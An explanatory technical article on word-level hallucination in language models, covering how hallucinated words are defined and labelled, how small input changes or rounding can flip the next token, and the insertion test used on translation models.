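# Word-level hallucination in language models and their sensitivity to small changes in input

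## What it means for a single word to be hallucinated

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Such models translate sentences, transcribe speech, summarise documents and answer questions in chat. Some of the words they produce have no basis in the source text, image or recording, or no basis in fact. Researchers call this hallucination, and it is easy to miss because the output is usually fluent.

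Much of the research judges whole sentences or whole answers, but one word can be enough to do harm. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, a study of Sinhala-to-English translation, point to legal and medical texts, where a single wrong number or name has consequences. One can ask whether a word is unsupported, and whether the model would have written a different word if the input had differed slightly, by a typo or a stray word. Answering one question does not settle the other, although the literature has often treated them together.

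### How a model writes one word

Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces every token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. From the tokens so far, the model computes one raw score for each entry in the vocabulary. This score is the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

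p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a model has written "Mike left" and only three tokens can follow: "Leeds" with a logit of 5, "Paris" with 4 and "early" with 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, which is 1 here. The ratio between the two highest probabilities depends only on the margin, so "Leeds" is exp(1), or about 2.7, times as probable as "Paris". Entropy, −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, measures how widely the probability is spread over the candidates. Here it is 0.93 bits. It would be zero if one token had all the probability, and 1.58 bits if all three were equally likely.

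The program still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "Leeds". Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "Paris" would appear in about 27 runs out of 100. A setting called temperature divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the share of "Paris" falls to 12%, and at 1.5 it rises to 32%. Nucleus sampling restricts the draw to the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke used a temperature of 1.5 with nucleus sampling to deliberately produce wrong sentences for training a detector, but they discarded almost two thirds of the results because they were too close to the original sentences.

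Greedy decoding removes chance from the output, but the output can still be wrong. If Mike was in Leeds but "Paris" has the highest logit, the model outputs "Paris" every time.

Each token then becomes input for the next. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, write the probability of the k-th token of a translation as P(y_k | y_<k, x), where x is the source sentence and y_<k is all the tokens the model has already written. Ordinary left-to-right decoding never goes back to correct a token, so a false word influences every word after it, just as a true one would. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, call the later tokens of a false passage "conditional tokens" because the model generates them from input that already contains an error. They find the first false token much easier to detect than the conditional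 ones.

### What a word should rest on

A translation model receives a sentence and a speech recogniser receives a recording, and the output of each should be based on that source. A chat model may also have a source, for instance when a user pastes in a report and asks for a summary, but often it has none. The question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023?" contains no facts from which to answer it, so the answer can only be checked against facts about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model names Haruki Murakami, although the winner was Jon Fosse.

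A word-level hallucination is an output word whose content is contradicted or unsupported by the source, or by established fact if there is no source. A hallucinated span is an unbroken run of such words.

For models that work from a source, the core of this definition goes back to Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*. They count a span of one or more tokens as hallucinated if the source does not support it, but exempt paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the source. Later work words the idea differently. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a hallucination as an output that the source does not entail. The annotation guidelines in *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a research competition known as SHROOM, describe output that is more specific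 than the reference answer allows. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a prediction task in which a detector takes the input and output and gives each token a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for likelier hallucinations.

Whether a word counts as hallucinated can depend on whether it is judged against the source or against the world. An output is unfaithful if the source does not support it, and unfactual if it is false of the world. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, give an example from commercial translation. The English source mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation inserts the words for "North Korea's". The insertion may well be factual, but it is unfaithful, and Vasileva and Sim note that it could be politically insensitive. Conversely,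 a correct translation of a false sentence is faithful but unfactual.

Liu and colleagues show how an answer can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. In their example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model is asked where Holmes lives and replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination, while a researcher in general question answering might not.

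Researchers have mostly measured faithfulness. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination and found only seven papers that checked outputs against outside knowledge. Part of the reason is that 31 of the 64 evaluated summarisation, where the source document is the natural standard.

A hallucinated word may contradict the source or add something that the source leaves open. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls contradictions intrinsic hallucinations and additions extrinsic ones. Zhou and colleagues illustrate both with one machine translation, which replaces "Mike" with "Jerry" and adds "happily", which has no basis in the source. An addition can turn out to be true, and so can a contradiction if the source is wrong.

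### Kinds of hallucination

The usual classification comes from translation research. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) distinguish natural hallucinations from hallucinations under perturbation. A natural hallucination is a severely inadequate output for an unaltered input. A hallucination under perturbation occurs when a small change to the input makes the output drastically different, so it can only be identified by comparing the two outputs. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) gives misspellings and capitalisation errors as typical changes, and adds that the new translation must be much worse than the old one. For example, a model might translate a German sentence about a train timetable correctly, but write about friendly hotel staff after a typo is introduced in one word.

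Natural hallucinations take two main forms. Detached output is fluent text that has little or nothing to do with the source. A model trained by Raunak and colleagues turned a German sentence about the need for rigorous controls into a speech beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". Oscillatory output repeats the same phrases. Guerreiro and colleagues report a definition of the philosophical term "aporia" that came out as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia".

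Detachment is a matter of degree. In the data of Guerreiro and colleagues, a complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm became a remark about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. Because only the city was kept, they call this output strongly, but not fully, detached. Vasileva and Sim extend the scale to milder cases in translations by large language models, where some sentences are correct except for a couple of plausible extra words, such as the Dutch insertion above. Oscillation also still occurs. One of their examples consists of the Italian word "aspetta" ("wait") repeated at great length.

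Labels on single words are useful for sentences that are mostly right. They add little when the output is fully detached from the input, since nearly every word would get the same label.

### One sentence, labelled word by word

Suppose a model must summarize an invented source, "Mike left Leeds on Monday but did not take his medicine," and writes "Mike left Paris, the capital of France, early on Monday." Two words are easy to judge, because "Paris" contradicts the source and "early" adds a detail that the source neither confirms nor denies. The labels for "the capital of France" depend on the rule. In the table, 1 marks a hallucinated word and 0 marks one that is not.

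| Rule | Mike | left | Paris | the | capital | of | France | early | on | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every word of an unsupported phrase | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark content words only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark only the words where an error begins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The share of hallucinated words is 60%, 40% or 20%, for the same sentence and the same source.

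Function words account for the difference between the top two rows. "The" and "of" are not false by themselves, but they are in the sentence only as parts of an unsupported phrase. Zhou and colleagues asked annotators to mark the fewest words whose removal or replacement would make the output faithful, which here means marking the whole phrase, including its function words. Translation adds a complication because languages differ in which words they require. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke explain that colloquial Sinhala often leaves out the subject. English grammar requires one, so the translation needs a word that has no counterpart in the source. An auxiliary verb added to satisfy English grammar is harmless, but a subject that the model had to guess may not be.

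Some words are wrong only because an earlier word was wrong. Suppose a model writes "Paris, the capital of France" where the source refers to Leeds. Paris is the capital of France, but the phrase doesn't match the source, and the model would probably not have mentioned France if it had written "Leeds". This can be counted as one mistake with four words that follow from it, or as five hallucinated words. Both counts are defensible, since the first locates the model's error and the second measures how much of the text a reader should distrust.

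Omissions cause the most trouble because they leave no output word to mark. The output does not mention the medicine, which is probably the most important thing in the source. A model that wrote only "Mike left Leeds on Monday" would have a perfect score. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) marks the missing words in the source instead. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Obeysekara and Jayatilleke mark omissions.

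Sometimes an omission produces a false statement. If "this is not a book" becomes "this is a book", every word of the output occurs in the source, but the output contradicts it. Zhou and colleagues mark "this is", the words next to the gap. This convention is workable, but it shows that being unsupported is fundamentally a property of statements, and that labeling a word is partly a decision about where to record the error.

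### The dispute over the term

Translation researchers have long complained that the term "hallucination" is overloaded. Raunak and colleagues wrote that hallucinations in their field "lack clear categorical definitions". A year later, Guerreiro and colleagues objected to "multiple and often overlapping definitions", which made it hard to connect findings across studies. Some researchers now avoid the word. Vasileva and Sim use "overgeneration" for all unwanted extra text and "confabulation" for fabricated content. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) use "error detection" in *Too Consistent to Detect*, a study of factual questions, because they find "hallucination" ambiguous.

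Researchers disagree even about simple cases. Zhou and colleagues count "Jerry" in place of "Mike" as a hallucination. Guerreiro and colleagues exclude wrong names because they consider them failed attempts to translate part of the source. Under the guidelines of Dale and colleagues, a wrong word counts as hallucinated only if it shares no category of meaning with a source word, has no semantic connection with it, and no reasonable theory explains how the two are related. "Paris" for "Leeds" would be a mistranslation under this test, since both are cities, while "early" would still be a hallucination.

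Researchers have stretched the term further for large language models, which fail in ways that older translation systems did not. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, separate detachment from the instruction and detachment from the source. According to Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, a trade-press article on this work, the scheme counts translation into the wrong language as instruction detachment and omitted content as source detachment. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) includes refusals to translate. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) studies a different failure, in which models invent words that do not exist in Irish. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these failures it counts, and the reader cannot always find out. Of the papers that Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed, five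 gave no definition, and in 11 it was unclear what the annotators had compared the output with.

*The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024) offers a logic-based synthesis of the classifications used for systems that turn data into text. Liu and colleagues (December 2025, revised June 2026) make the most ambitious attempt to bring order to the definitions. They define hallucination as a mismatch with a reference world model, which is an explicit statement of what counts as true for the task. It can be a document, a database, the rules and position of a chess game, or the current state of a web page. The evaluator must also state which part of this world the language model can see, and which source to trust when sources conflict. Once these choices are fixed, each claim in the output is true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

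This works well in the Sherlock Holmes case. The model's reply is a hallucination if the passage has priority and is not if the real world does, so people don't have to agree on what "hallucination" means. The proposal leaves more open in the sentence about Mike. "Mike left Paris" is false, but whether he left early is unknown, and the definition doesn't count an unknown claim as a hallucination unless the evaluator adds the rule that whatever the source does not state is false. Most definitions in translation and summarisation would count "early" without that rule. The proposal also applies to claims rather than single words, so it gives no guidance on whether the "of" in "the capital of France" should be marked.

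Liu and colleagues answer several objections. One is that hallucination is a problem of confidence, because training rewards models for guessing when they should express uncertainty. They reply that a web agent with an incorrect representation of the page will still fail at its task even if it expresses uncertainty. This is true, but such an agent has made no false claim, so it has not hallucinated by their own definition. The two sides seem to disagree more about causes and remedies than about which outputs count as hallucinations. Another objection is that every task has its own methods and needs no common definition. Their reply to this is stronger, because without a common definition nobody can tell why a model improves on summaries and gets worse on facts.

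### Support and stability

Liu and colleagues propose judging one output for one input, without considering whether a typo in the input would change the output. The older classification mixes support and stability. A hallucination under perturbation is unstable by definition. A natural hallucination may be stable or unstable, and the only way to find out is to alter the input and run the model again.

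Translation models often change their output after a small change in input without introducing an error. For example, a typo can make a model switch from one correct word to another, which does the reader no harm. Fadaee and Monz (2020), in *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, made trivial changes to sentences while keeping them correct in grammar and meaning. The translations changed in unexpected ways for 26% of the variations with an older type of network and for 19% with the Transformer, the design behind current language models. The result was a mistranslation only in the worst cases.

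A model can also be consistently wrong. Tan and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly under greedy decoding and drew 15 more answers to each at a temperature of 0.5. For some questions, all 15 repeated the same wrong answer. In larger models, errors that varied between draws were much rarer, while repeated errors were as common or slightly more common. The experiment varied the random draw but not the wording of the question, so it is indirect evidence about sensitivity to changes in input. It does show that a false answer can be firmly fixed in a model, and a model could repeat the same false word under every rewording.

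The invented examples below show the four combinations for single words. In each, the source is "Mike left Leeds on Monday" and the perturbation is the misspelling "Mondya". Support refers to the word the model writes after the misspelling is introduced.

| | Stable under perturbation | Unstable under perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | The model writes "Leeds" with and without the typo. | The model writes "left" without the typo and "departed" with it. |
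| Unsupported by the source | The model writes "Paris" with and without the typo. | The model writes "Leeds" without the typo and "Paris" with it. |

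## Theory of how a small input change alters the next word

A language model computes the next word through a fixed sequence of calculations, so one can trace a typo through the model and state exactly when it will change the word. It is harder to determine whether typos usually do. Some researchers describe language models as chaotic systems, while others have proved that transformers tend to be insensitive to small changes.

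### From a typo to a different word

In the earlier example, a typo turns "Monday" into "Mondya" in the source sentence "Mike left Leeds on Monday". "Monday" is probably a single token, whereas the misspelling breaks into pieces such as "Mond" and "ya". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an update to the vector at each position. Part of this update, called attention, is a weighted average over the vectors at other positions. Attention carries the effect of the typo to the last position, where the model computes the next token.

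The top layer's output at the last position is a vector called the final hidden state, h. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 components. The model also stores an output vector w_i for each token in the vocabulary, and the logit of token i is the dot product z_i = w_i · h. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) writes this step for the whole vocabulary as a matrix multiplied by h. If the typo changes h by Δh, the logit of token i changes by w_i · Δh.

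Let a be the leading token and b the runner-up, with margin m = z_a − z_b. Token b overtakes a exactly when

(w_b − w_a) · Δh > m

A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so a flip also requires

‖Δh‖ > m / ‖w_b − w_a‖

Any other token can overtake a in the same way, with its own distance from the leader in place of m.

The second inequality gives only a minimum length for Δh. If the two output vectors are 2 apart and the margin is 0.1, Δh must be longer than 0.05, and a change of about that length is enough only if it points in the direction from w_a to w_b. A change of any length at right angles to that direction leaves the margin the same. In 4,096 dimensions, a random change is nearly at right angles to any given direction, and its projection onto that direction is typically 1/64 of its length. Real typos do not move h in random directions, so this figure does not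 estimate their effect, but it shows why the length of Δh is a poor guide to whether a word will change.

For example, "Leeds" could have a logit of 5.0 and "Paris" 4.9, with all other tokens negligible. The typo shifts the difference between the two logits by 0.2 in favour of "Paris".

| Margin before | "Leeds" before | Margin after | "Leeds" after | Greedy output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | −0.1 | 0.475 | Paris |
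| 3.0 | 0.953 | 2.8 | 0.943 | Leeds |

With a margin of 0.1, the shift swaps the two probabilities and greedy decoding outputs the wrong city. With a margin of 3, the same shift lowers the probability of "Leeds" by one percentage point and the output doesn't change.

Under sampling, the chance that the next word changes grows gradually with the shift in probabilities, instead of jumping at a threshold. In the near-tie, the typo raises the probability of "Paris" from 47.5% to 52.5%. If the program used the same random numbers for both inputs, the word would change in about 5 runs out of 100, whereas under greedy decoding it changes every time.

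### How one changed word spreads

Once the model has written "Paris", it continues from "Mike left Paris", so the two runs now differ by a whole word in the output as well as a typo in the input. Later margins may be wide enough to keep the following words the same, as they often would be if the model had only switched from "left" to "departed". Otherwise, later words change too.

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) describes this process in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning. The researchers added tiny random vectors to the embeddings of a prompt and decoded greedily. At first the altered and unaltered runs produced identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then at some step a different token scored highest in the altered run, and the texts quickly diverged. About 90% of the pairs of runs followed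 this pattern.

They also restricted attention to the most recent tokens. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated, because nothing carried the disturbance forward. The runs also never separated at intermediate window lengths, because the disturbed prompt had left the window before any token flipped, leaving only identical text. With long windows, the runs separated after a delay. A typo can therefore remain in the context without visible effect until the model reaches a word with a narrow enough margin.

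Some input changes lead a model into text that is hard to leave. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, studied repetition loops, which translation researchers call oscillatory output, in the older open models GPT-2 and Pythia. Farid found that the margin between the repeated token and the highest-scoring alternative grows as the loop continues and then levels off. A disturbance that could have prevented the first repetition may therefore be far too weak to stop the tenth.

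### Rounding errors and identical prompts

Even an unaltered prompt can produce two different outputs under greedy decoding, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can change the total. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap and is rounded away.

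A graphics processor splits long sums into parts, and the order of addition depends on the hardware and on how many requests it handles together (the batch size). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports a finding by Thinking Machines Lab that this dependence on batch size is a primary reason most language-model services appear nondeterministic to users. The same prompt can therefore get different answers depending on how many other requests the server is handling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that an attacker could infer a provider's hardware or load from such differences.

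Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running four models of seven or eight billion parameters with greedy decoding. They used the same prompts under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, or nearly three problems, and zero in a 32-bit format. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long chains of reasoning, had a standard deviation of only 1.71 points in bfloat16. Rounding has more chances to change a token in a long answer, and the reasoning models also often had very small gaps between their top two candidates.

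In one of their examples, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, but in another run of the same prompt "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The logit margin between the two words fell from about 0.125 to almost nothing. In the first run, the logit gaps between all the listed candidates are roughly whole multiples of 0.125, which is the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32. With spacing this coarse, two tokens can be one rounding step away from a tie.

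A rounding error shows up in the finished text only if it is large enough to change which token ranks first. *Beyond Reproducibility* therefore examines token probabilities, which also show smaller effects.

### Condition numbers and constructed near-ties

Islam and colleagues asked how rounding errors grow inside the network. Their main measure is the directional condition number. If f(x) is the final hidden state for input embeddings x, v is a direction of length 1 and ε is a small step, the number is approximately

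κ = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

A value of 100 means that moving the embeddings by 0.001 in direction v moves h by 0.1. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with general-knowledge questions and harmful requests as prompts.

They found three regimes, depending on the size of the step. For the prompt they examined most closely, steps below roughly 10⁻¹⁰ disappear in rounding and h stays bit-for-bit identical. Larger but still microscopic steps enter a chaotic regime, where rounding errors dominate and the response is much the same in every direction. With steps as large as 0.1, the real difference between inputs dominates, and some directions matter much more than others. Higher precision moves the boundaries between the regimes but does not remove them.

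In a further test, the researchers moved the embeddings in a series of tiny steps and divided each change in h by the length of the step. The median was zero for both models and both sets of prompts, while the means ranged from 263,000 to 8.8 million. Most steps left h unchanged, but a few made it jump, and dividing a jump by a tiny step gives a very large number.

The jumps were small, with the largest drift in h over a series ranging from about 0.0001 to 0.015. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt set, the average and smallest margins agree to four decimal places, so rounding hardly changed the margin between the top two tokens. Averaging over 100 slightly disturbed runs also brought one condition number down from above 900 to near 600, close to the 615 that follows from the network's derivatives. The figures in the millions therefore reflect the computer's arithmetic more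 than the function the model has learned.

To test whether rounding can change a word, they started from the prompt "The capital of France is" and chose an embedding at which the top two logits were almost equal. They laid grids with a spacing of 10⁻¹⁰ around this point and recorded which of the two tokens had the higher logit at each grid point. The higher-scoring token differed between 15.4% to 16.3% of neighbouring points, and each grid divided into roughly 800 separate regions.

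This is good evidence that a near-tie has no clean boundary on a real computer, but it is weak evidence about typos. Islam and colleagues built the near-tie on purpose and note that the top token should normally have a clear lead on this prompt, so the 16% does not estimate how often words flip in ordinary use. A typo also replaces whole embeddings, a change many orders of magnitude larger than 10⁻¹⁰. Under Islam and colleagues' classification, a typo most likely belongs to the regime in which differences between inputs outweigh rounding.

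### How far a reworded prompt moves the hidden state

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, deal with changes of realistic size. They compare two prompts with the same meaning, whose hidden states h₀ and h₁ differ by Δh, and approximate the change in the log probability of a token y with the first term of a Taylor expansion, that is, by treating the model as a straight line near h₀:

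Δ log p(y) ≈ ∇ log p(y | h₀) · Δh

As with the flip condition, the right-hand side is at most the length of the gradient times ‖Δh‖, so this product is an approximate upper bound on the left-hand side.

The two accounts are connected at the final hidden state, the vector from which the logits are computed. If only a and b compete, the gradient of log p_a with respect to that vector is (1 − p_a)(w_a − w_b). This is the same difference of output vectors, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in a. In the worked example, the factor is 0.475 for the near-tie and 0.047 for the margin of 3, which is why the same shift changed the first probability by five percentage points and the second by one.

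Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to four billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama3.2-3B, ‖Δh‖ between prompts with the same meaning grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. By contrast, an image classifier moved its representations of same-class pictures closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models move the representations of equivalent prompts apart, which makes the bound too loose to guarantee similar probabilities.

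They also found that keyboard typos moved the hidden state further than changes in spacing, capitals or punctuation did, and that paraphrases moved it least. Their explanation is that a typo breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. The order would probably be reversed for a human reader. In nearly all the models, the template around a question accounted for more of the variation in the logits than the question did.

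The explanation has weak points. Even when the upper bound is high, the change in probability can be small, because Δh may be nearly at right angles to the gradient. The first-order expansion is also accurate only for small Δh, and 70 is probably not small. Part of the growth may reflect longer vectors, since Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* that hidden states in a 40-layer Qwen model grow exponentially with depth. Two of Liu and Chu's results do support the explanation. Sensitivity fell when they forced Δh to zero at a chosen layer, and within each model family a higher average bound went with a higher score on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

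### Lyapunov exponents

Claims that language models are chaotic usually rest on the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearby states of a system separate. If their distance is δ₀ at the start and δ_t after t steps, then

λ = (1/t) ln(δ_t / δ₀)

With λ = 0.1 per step, the distance grows by a factor of about 2.7 every ten steps. With a negative λ, it shrinks. The strict definition of λ takes the limit of infinitely many steps and an infinitely small starting distance. A positive λ in a system that stays within bounds is the standard sign of chaos.

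Language models do not fit this definition neatly. Farid separates three processes that can be iterated: layers, training steps and generated tokens. A model has between 6 and about 100 layers, so only a finite-time exponent makes sense across layers. During generation, the context grows with every token and never returns to an earlier state. Exponents measured on different processes are not comparable, even for the same model.

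Li and colleagues disturbed a single component of a hidden state and followed the disturbance into the next layer. In their one example, the sentence "Cats are animals", the disturbance mostly shrank in shallow layers and grew in deep ones. Jaca and colleagues followed a disturbance through the whole stack of layers in their model and found nearly the opposite pattern, with rapid growth in the first few layers, then a levelling off, and shrinkage towards the end. The two methods differ, but there is currently no agreement on where in the network small changes grow. In Farid's experiments on Pythia, training made each layer stretch disturbances more, but the directions that successive layers stretched became less aligned, so total growth cannot be calculated simply by multiplying the growth in single layers.

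For their main analysis, Jaca and colleagues iterate over generated tokens. Exponential curves fitted their data poorly because the distance between two runs stays small and then jumps when a token changes. They therefore also report the number of tokens until the first difference, which is more informative for questions about words and does not assume chaos.

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) feeds the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, back into the model, whereas ordinary generation feeds back the embedding of one chosen token. The prompt and context length stay fixed. This loop has a continuous state, so the usual mathematics applies. It showed positive finite-time exponents in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, depending on the temperature and on a vector that Jones added inside the network. In the smallest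 model, changing only how the computer batched the loops changed the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 periodic ones.

Jones also derives the loop's sensitivity as the product of two factors. One comes from the network, and the other is the spread of the token embeddings under the current probabilities, divided by the temperature. For two tokens, this spread is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.249 in the near-tie of the worked example and 0.045 at the margin of 3. The loop is therefore most sensitive when the leading tokens have similar probabilities, as the flip condition would suggest. Jones stresses that ordinary generation with a growing context is a different system, so the exponents do not apply to it.

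### Theorems on low sensitivity

Other theoretical work suggests that transformers respond too little to small changes. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that changing one symbol other than the last in an input of n symbols changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by n.

The proof relies on attention being an average. If every attention score lies between −A and A, each position's weight is at most about exp(2A)/(n − 1). The changed symbol therefore contributes a share of order 1/n to every other position in the first layer, and Hahn shows by induction that the effect remains of order 1/n in later layers. The constant grows exponentially with the number of layers and steeply with A, but it does not depend on n.

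Hahn's theorem bounds the influence of replacing one symbol, and that influence falls as the input gets longer. The exponential growth in the formula comes from depth. Islam and colleagues cite this paper as proof that the condition numbers of transformers grow exponentially with input length, but the theorem contains no condition number and does not support that claim. Their own measurements do not rely on the citation, but it should not count as evidence that long prompts make a model more fragile.

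The theorem also does not prove that long prompts are safe. If A is 5 and the input has 1,000 tokens, Hahn's formula still allows a single token to receive up to 96% of the attention, so the bound is still weak at that length. Hahn also cautions that the results are asymptotic and do not necessarily reveal limits of practical systems.

Low sensitivity in h can even make words easier to flip. Suppose that changing one symbol ought to change the answer from a to b, and that the model answers correctly both times, with margins m and m′. The arithmetic behind the flip condition then gives

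m + m′ ≤ ‖w_b − w_a‖ ‖Δh‖

If Δh shrinks as the input grows, both margins must shrink with it. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) describes the same effect in a model that accepts or rejects strings. The model may classify every string correctly but give the right answer a probability only just above one half, so rounding can change the answer. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the input length n removes the problem.

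Hahn's bound also fails for transformers with layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector and can magnify small differences. Nearly all real models include a step of this kind. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) replaced the bound with a result about learning. They define a function's average sensitivity as the number of input bits that would each reverse the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. This value is 1 for a function that returns the first bit and n for parity (whether the number of ones is even), because flipping any of the n input bits changes the parity.

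"Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?" proves that a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function on long inputs only if its parameters are almost exactly right, since a tiny random change to them would ruin the result. Training rarely finds such isolated solutions. In one experiment, transformers trained on part of the table of a random function of ten bits predicted the rest, and the completed functions were less sensitive than the originals. Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty with parity, because each step then depends on only a few symbols.

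The result is asymptotic and covers only functions with a single output in transformer encoders, which read the whole input at once, whereas chat models are decoders and write sequences. Low average sensitivity also allows exceptions. A majority vote over bits has low average sensitivity, but with five ones and four zeros, flipping any of the five ones reverses the outcome. A language model could likewise be stable on most inputs but sensitive to small changes when its top candidates for the next word are nearly tied, so the theorems are compatible with the experiments on rounding.

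In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that certain different inputs to a decoder produce final hidden states that are arbitrarily close together, and that low-precision arithmetic makes this worse. The model can therefore miss a change that ought to matter. If a user inserts "not" into a long document and the final hidden state barely moves, the next word stays the same and may now be false.

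### Changed words and false words

The flip condition contains no term for the source. It applies equally to a flip from "left" to "departed" and one from "Leeds" to "Paris", though only the second flip produces a false word. Explaining that error requires explaining why "Paris" had a logit of 4.9 when the source mentions only Leeds. This depends on what the model learned in training and how well it uses the source, which neither a condition number nor a Lyapunov exponent measures.

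Li and colleagues nevertheless suggest that hallucination is a consequence of chaos, with small deviations growing until the text no longer matches reality. Their evidence is indirect. When they zeroed the 5% of activations closest to zero in every layer, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. But this damages the whole network instead of slightly changing its input, and they did not test whether false words appear where the exponents are high. Instability also cannot explain errors that return in every sample, such as the repeated wrong answers that Tan and colleagues collected. Researchers ran a more direct test in 2018, when they trained a translation model that could not behave chaotically and checked whether it still hallucinated.

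## Experiments that insert one word into a translation model's input

In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Lee, Firat and colleagues (2018) found that adding a single word to a source sentence could make a translation system write text "completely untethered from the source material", which they called hallucination. They built the model that could not behave chaotically as one of several attempts to fix this problem. Many later perturbation tests on translation models are variants of their test.

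The models in these experiments are long out of date. Most were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time, and all were far smaller than the multilingual models that researchers have since tested in similar ways. Their error rates therefore can't be used to estimate those of current systems. The experiments are still useful because they tested several explanations of why a small change in the input can produce unrelated words.

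### The insertion test

The test needs a translation model and a set of source sentences with human reference translations. It has four steps:

1. Translate the source sentence and compare the result with the reference. Keep the sentence only if a score called adjusted BLEU is above 0.09.
2. Insert one token into the source sentence.
3. Translate the altered sentence.
4. Compare the new translation with the model's first translation. If adjusted BLEU is below 0.01, count a hallucination.

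BLEU is a standard measure of how far two texts overlap. Let p_n be the share of n-word sequences in one text that also occur in the other, and let B be a penalty that falls below 1 when the output is too short. Ordinary BLEU combines sequences of one to four words with equal weights:

BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼

According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of the paper, Lee and colleagues gave single words a weight of 1 and word pairs a weight of 0.8, and ignored longer sequences. In the usual formula, these weights give

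adjusted BLEU = B × p₁ × p₂^0.8

In an invented example, the German sentence "Mike hat Leeds am Montag verlassen" has the reference translation "Mike left Leeds on Monday". The model first writes "On Monday Mike left Leeds". All five words and three of the four word pairs occur in the reference, so the score is 1 × 0.75^0.8, or 0.79, and the translation passes the first check. The table shows three translations the model might write with "und" ("and") inserted at the start of the German sentence.

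| New translation | Shared words | Shared pairs | Adjusted BLEU | Counted as a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The staff were very friendly | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Mike departed from Leeds Monday | 3 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 | Yes |
| On Monday Mike left Paris | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.64 | No |

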